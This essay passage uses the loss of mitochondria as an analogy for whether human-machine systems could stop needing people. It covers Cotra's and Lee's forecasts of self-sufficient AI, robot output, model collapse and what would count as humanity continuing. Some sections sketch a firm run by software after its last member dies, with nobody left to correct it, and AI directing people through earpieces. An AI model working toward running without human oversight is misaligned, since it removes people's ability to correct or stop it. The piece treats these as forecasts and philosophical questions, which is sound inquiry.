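The absence of mitochondria is hard to prove, because researchers had previously overlooked shrunken ones in other microbes. The evidence for it is mainly genetic. In *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria*, Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023) searched the genomes of *Monocercomonoides* and two related gut microbes for typical mitochondrial proteins and found no convincing example. The same methods found such proteins in two free-living relatives that have mitochondria, so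 the searches were able to detect them. If all three gut microbes inherited the loss from a common ancestor, it happened about 100 million years ago.

This is the only known loss of mitochondria. One remaining job may be enough to preserve a partner, provided that nothing else can do it. In *Entamoeba histolytica*, which causes dysentery, the shrunken mitochondrion makes neither energy nor iron-sulphur clusters, but the parasite has kept it, probably because it makes a sulphur compound that the parasite needs to form cysts.

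### How far the comparison goes

A cell needs its mitochondria only as long as nothing else does their job. Similarly, if the software in Ruth's office can't work without her approval, the office can't remove her today, but it could once another program supplied that approval, however long she had been part of the system. Connecting her brain more closely to the software wouldn't prevent this. It might even make her easier to replace, because the software could learn from her brain how to do what she does, just as many genes from the bacterium that became mitochondria kept working after they moved to the cell's nucleus.

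The fact that mitochondria have almost never disappeared is weak evidence that people would keep their place in human-machine systems. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired their substitute for mitochondria by accident, whereas firms pay engineers to look for substitutes for human work, because it is slow and costs wages.

Unlike mitochondria, people can see that a machine is about to replace them, and they can refuse to train it, vote for laws against it or keep the right to switch it off. Machines are also much less able at present to do without people than *Monocercomonoides* was to do without its mitochondria. The cell could already feed itself and divide, while a data centre can't build another data centre without people.

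The greatest difference for the person is that she may be able to manage on her own after losing her place, whereas a mitochondrion can't live outside its cell. If Ruth's office stops needing her, she can leave and write her own letters, provided that she still knows how and that the implant isn't doing something her brain can no longer do. Practising without the machine would make her less dependent on the office, though it wouldn't make the office need her.

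## Whether the system could continue without people

A human-machine system can depend on people in two ways. It depends on them causally if it needs them to keep running, as a lorry needs fuel. It depends on them constitutively if it would no longer count as the same kind of system without them, just as a duet becomes a solo if one player leaves and the other keeps playing.

The term "integrated system" refers to brains and machines that think or work together, so by definition no such system exists once the last person has died, however well the machines are running. The definition doesn't settle whether the machine part would keep going, or whether whatever kept going would be a continuation of the mixed system or something else.

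### A firm whose last member dies

Suppose Ruth's office is a company, and software takes over each person's work when they retire or die. Eventually only one director remains. He dies on a Friday, and on Monday the software chooses a campaign, sends the letters and pays the rent from the company's account.

Traditionally, a partnership ended when a partner died, while a corporation could outlive its founders. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law already allows a company with no members, run by software under its operating agreement. Other lawyers disagree. A legislature could settle the dispute with one sentence of statute, but the software would keep operating whatever the law said.

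Whether the firm survived the director's death depends on what a firm is. It survived if a firm is a set of routines with a purpose, but if a firm is a group of people acting together, it ended when he died and only a running machine remains. If he had stopped reading the letters years earlier, even their quality is unchanged. Under either definition, there is no longer anyone who could decide that the office is campaigning for the wrong thing.

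The software can carry on like this because only one firm has lost its people.

### If people vanished tomorrow

A removal test takes everyone away at once and asks what fails, and when.

The first failures would come within hours. Fibre, cable and mobile networks all run on grid power, and Practical Engineering (2022) explains that most telecommunications sites have batteries for four to eight hours. Data centres often have generators as well, but these need fuel deliveries. According to The Straight Dope, how long electricity would last depends on how long each power station can run unattended and how many must fail before they bring down the whole grid. Popular Science's *Without humans, what would happen to Earth?* notes that coal and gas stations need a steady supply of fuel. Nuclear stations need cooling even after they shut down. Quartz estimates that their backup generators would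 run out of fuel and reactors would start to overheat within about one to two weeks of the last operator leaving.

Some machines would last longer. National Geographic describes microgrids that combine solar panels or wind turbines with storage and automatic controls, and need little human attention. A data centre with its own microgrid could keep running after cities lost power.

After some months without people, the system's main problem would be repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 processors, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware. Software dealt with nearly all of them by restarting the work, so a data centre can tolerate many faults as long as it has spare working machines. It would gradually run out of spare machines, fans, batteries and pumps, but it could last for years by running fewer and fewer processors.

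To last longer than that, the machines would have to make new chips. They would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers with lithography machines, and make spare parts for those machines. No company does all of this, and every stage employs people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, and says she would like somebody to do a proper count.

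### Robots in 2026

Machines would need bodies to do this work. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year. Most are arms fixed in one place, so they can't get to a broken pump.

Humanoid robots could in principle use the stairs and tools that people use, but they are much rarer. The federation counted about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to Kitson (2026), *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025*. Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026) puts total production at over 20,000, ten times the figure for 2024, but reports that only about a tenth of the robots were in real-world use, mostly in small trials. Many buyers wanted the robots to collect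 training data, and carmakers testing them usually had fewer than ten, according to Antena 3's *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume*. Shipments in the first half of 2026 exceeded production for all of 2025, according to Yu (2026), *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*.

In September 2026, the Chinese company UBTech began production at a factory with a capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year, which Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) presents as "robots making robots". The Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* explains that the capacity figure is a design target and that the humanoids don't assemble one another from start to finish. They load, sort and carry parts, while specialised machinery and human workers do much of the precise assembly. Jacobs's *These humanoid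 robots can only work half as fast as humans* reports that UBTech has admitted its Walker S2 achieves only 30 to 50 per cent of a human worker's productivity. A person has to change the robot's hands when it switches tasks.

### When machines might manage alone

Cotra (2026) uses the removal test to make a forecast. *Self-sufficient AI*, first published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips, power stations, factories and robots it needs. Cotra says that AI clearly lacks the necessary abilities today, but she thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

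Being able to do people's work wouldn't be enough for AI to keep the system running without them. If companies still employed people to run power stations when those people disappeared, the machines might not be able to build and deploy enough robots in time to save the grid. Cotra expects only a short delay between AI becoming able to do such work and taking it over, because chip makers and AI companies would have strong reasons to automate their own work as soon as they could.

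The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written for years about robots and self-driving cars, thinks it will take much longer for AI to stop needing humans. In his debate with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he gives a median of 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance that it happens in the next 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never does. Six years before the debate, he had seen delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. They needed no technological breakthrough, but by the time of the debate they still hadn't spread everywhere, and he suspects that repairs and thin profits held them back.

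Lee and Cotra disagree partly about whether robots lack good bodies or good minds. Lee thinks nobody is close to matching the human hand, with its many touch sensors, or the body's ability to work for decades and heal its own cuts. Cotra suspects that control is the bigger problem. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supports her view with examples from remote control and prosthetics. People have handled radioactive material with mechanical arms since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch. Since skilled people can do so much with crude hardware, better minds might make today's robots far more useful. However, those people could get somebody else to repair their equipment, so the examples don't show that robots could keep working without people.

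The number of robots could grow quickly. If factories make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double production every year, they will have made about 51 million by the end of 2035, roughly one for each worker if Cotra's "tens of millions" means 50 million. If each robot wore out after a week, factories would have to replace all 50 million every week, and they would not reach that rate until 2042. So on these assumptions, even such poor durability would cause a delay of only seven years. This result depends on production doubling every year, which Lee doubts will happen with robots that break down so often, because nobody would make money from them.

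Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart chip production. His reason is that so much of the knowledge is tacit, such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on much of this work because it's profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. If people disappeared suddenly, those systems would have to learn it before their existing chips wore out.

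Cotra also mentions that a superintelligent system might avoid the need for most of these factories by designing tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades to develop. Nobody can describe the technology in detail, so it's hard to give a useful estimate of its probability.

### Nearly automatic is not enough

Binder estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that physical output could double about every year without new technology if the economy reinvested everything, including in more robots. The calculation assumes AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, which he says doesn't exist yet.

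He considers the objection that some tasks might be hard to automate. He replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone whose job had been automated could do the remaining tasks. That is a good answer about growth, but in a removal test nobody would be left to do the twentieth task, and if the other tasks depended on it, the whole system would eventually stop.

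Like the brain's share of the processing, mining can be a small share of the work and still be essential. Binder points out that mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its cost would barely slow growth. But without any mining, the machines would be limited to whatever they could recycle.

Lee expects robots to take over 95 to 99 per cent of the work in many jobs, while people keep the rest, such as carrying parts to a machine or connecting cables in a crawl space. He doubts that a few thousand people could do all the remaining work, because it has to be done on site, and a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile. An economy could therefore produce nearly everything by machine and hardly miss its workers, in Restrepo's sense, but still be unable to keep running without them.

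The work left to people might not involve much thinking. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before AI became fully self-sufficient, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Such a society would still need people for physical work but not for their judgement. They could refuse to work, which would give them some power until machines could replace them.

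### Learning without new human data

Machines have also depended on people for the text they learn from. In "AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

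Each model learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's output and loses rare things that don't appear in the sample. Suppose a program estimates the variance of people's heights from 100 measurements, generates 100 new heights from a distribution with that variance, and repeats the process on those. With the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, the variance falls by 1 per cent per generation on average, so about half of it is gone after 69 generations.

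Shumailov and colleagues also found that keeping a tenth of the original text made the decline much milder, so their result may not mean that AI will always need people to keep writing. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) examines what happens if each model learns from all the earlier data, real and synthetic, instead of only the latest batch. In a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so by the hundredth it is a hundred times the original. If the data accumulate, the error after *n* generations is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*² times the original, a sum that never exceeds about 1.64.

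*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) emphasises that the proportion of real data can fall towards zero without causing collapse, provided that the original data stay in the mixture. According to *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), accumulating data in this way prevents collapse in sufficiently well-behaved models, but some other models collapse anyway. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. Researchers still disagree about how much real data is enough. But real data can come from an archive, which would outlast its authors if machines maintained it.

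In these studies, the models get no signal about which synthetic examples are bad. Since 2025, developers have made much more use of tasks whose answers a computer can check. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a language model attempt mathematics and programming problems many times and rewarded correct answers. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent, without any worked solutions from people at that stage. In "Absolute Zero" (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model invent the programming problems too, and a computer checked its answers by running the code. Both projects started with models that had already learned from human text.

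Unlike Ruth's choice of campaigns, maintaining a power station is a task of this kind, because a turbine either turns or it doesn't. Machines could learn a good deal from such results without people. They would also have less need to keep up with new human language once people stopped producing it.

### Butler's bees and Lovelock's cool planet

Two older arguments suggest that machines would have reasons to keep people, or at least other living things. Samuel Butler made one of them in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its machines. Three chapters form "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the country to destroy them. Its author expects machines to evolve beyond their makers, and answers the objection that they can't reproduce by comparing them to red clover, which has a reproductive system even though it needs bumblebees to pollinate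 it. Machines could likewise reproduce with people's help.

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, one writer argues that machines would need people to build, fuel and repair them. He therefore hopes that machines would treat people kindly, and thinks they might rule harshly but wouldn't destroy humanity. Another Erewhonian writer replies that machines are only limbs outside the body, an idea rather like cognitive extension.

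Butler's argument makes human labour indispensable, which fits the present well. But it gives no reason why people would stay necessary once robots can do the same work, just as clover would not need bees if something else carried its pollen. The labour also doesn't have to involve understanding, since a bee can pollinate clover without understanding it. In the society with earpieces, people would work in the same way, directed by somebody else's thoughts.

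James Lovelock, who proposed that living things help regulate the Earth's climate, argues in *Novacene* (2019) that future electronic beings would have reason to preserve life. He calls these beings cyborgs, though they have no biological parts, and expects them to think thousands of times faster than people. They may regard people much as people regard plants. But he thinks they would still want to live on Earth, and living things would help keep it cool enough for them as the Sun slowly brightens.

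Machines that multiplied quickly would certainly have to deal with the heat they produced. Human energy use now releases about 20 terawatts of heat. If that amount doubled every year, it would roughly match the present warming effect of human greenhouse gases in about six years. Forests and plankton couldn't offset such growth, so the machines would have to limit it or cool the planet some other way. If they found another way to cool it, they would need the biosphere less.

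Even if Lovelock is right that machines would need a cool Earth, this gives them a stronger reason to preserve plants and microbes than people. Plants and microbes influenced the climate for billions of years before people existed, and human activity is now warming it. Machines might keep people out of gratitude or curiosity, but neither motive follows from needing a cool Earth.

### What would count as humanity continuing

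Suppose machines did keep going after the last biological human died. Some of them might be uploads of particular people, and others might have learned their values from human writing. Whether humanity would then have ended depends on what one thinks had to continue:

| What has to continue | Would uploads be enough? | Would machines with learned human values be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The biological species | No | No |
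| The same persons | Yes, if people survive uploading | No |
| Human ways of thinking and valuing | Yes, as long as they keep them | Yes, if the machines really hold the values |
| Lives that go well for someone | Only if uploads are conscious | Only if the machines are conscious |

On the simplest view, the biological one, *Homo sapiens* is a species of animal and is extinct when its last member dies, whatever data the machines keep. In a stranger case, machines store human embryos and raise children from them a century later. No adult or child would be alive during that century, but the new people would descend from the old ones in the ordinary biological way.

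Others care about persons more than about animals. If uploading preserves people, removing every biological brain doesn't remove every person, and a population of uploads might still be doing human thinking. The system could even depend on that thinking. An uploaded chip engineer would know the settings that Lee worries about losing, so machines that included her might pass the removal test sooner than machines without her. But competition could eliminate this human way of thinking too, as it does in Bostrom's story of the outsourcers.

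In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec saw intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, even if they were not copies of anyone. Parents don't usually think their family has ended because their children think differently. The comparison has some merit, since language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing. But a model can describe kindness accurately without being kind, and machines that began with human values might lose them over many generations. Children also grow up with relatives who can argue with them about what matters, while machines that outlived the last person could argue only with each other and with what people had written.

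People who care mainly about whether lives go well may not much mind whether the remaining minds count as human. To them, a happy society of unfamiliar minds would be better than a miserable society of uploaded human minds. But if the machines feel nothing, they could preserve every human poem and keep running for a million years without any of it being good for anyone. People who value knowledge or beauty for its own sake might still think something worthwhile remained.

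Whether such machines would "really" be humanity may be what Parfit called an empty question, but people could still disagree about whether to welcome such a future. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do has a point only if others live after them. Ruth, for example, could hardly see the point of campaigning to change a law if nobody would be left to live under it, and she might want to know a great deal about the machines before she counted them as somebody living under it.
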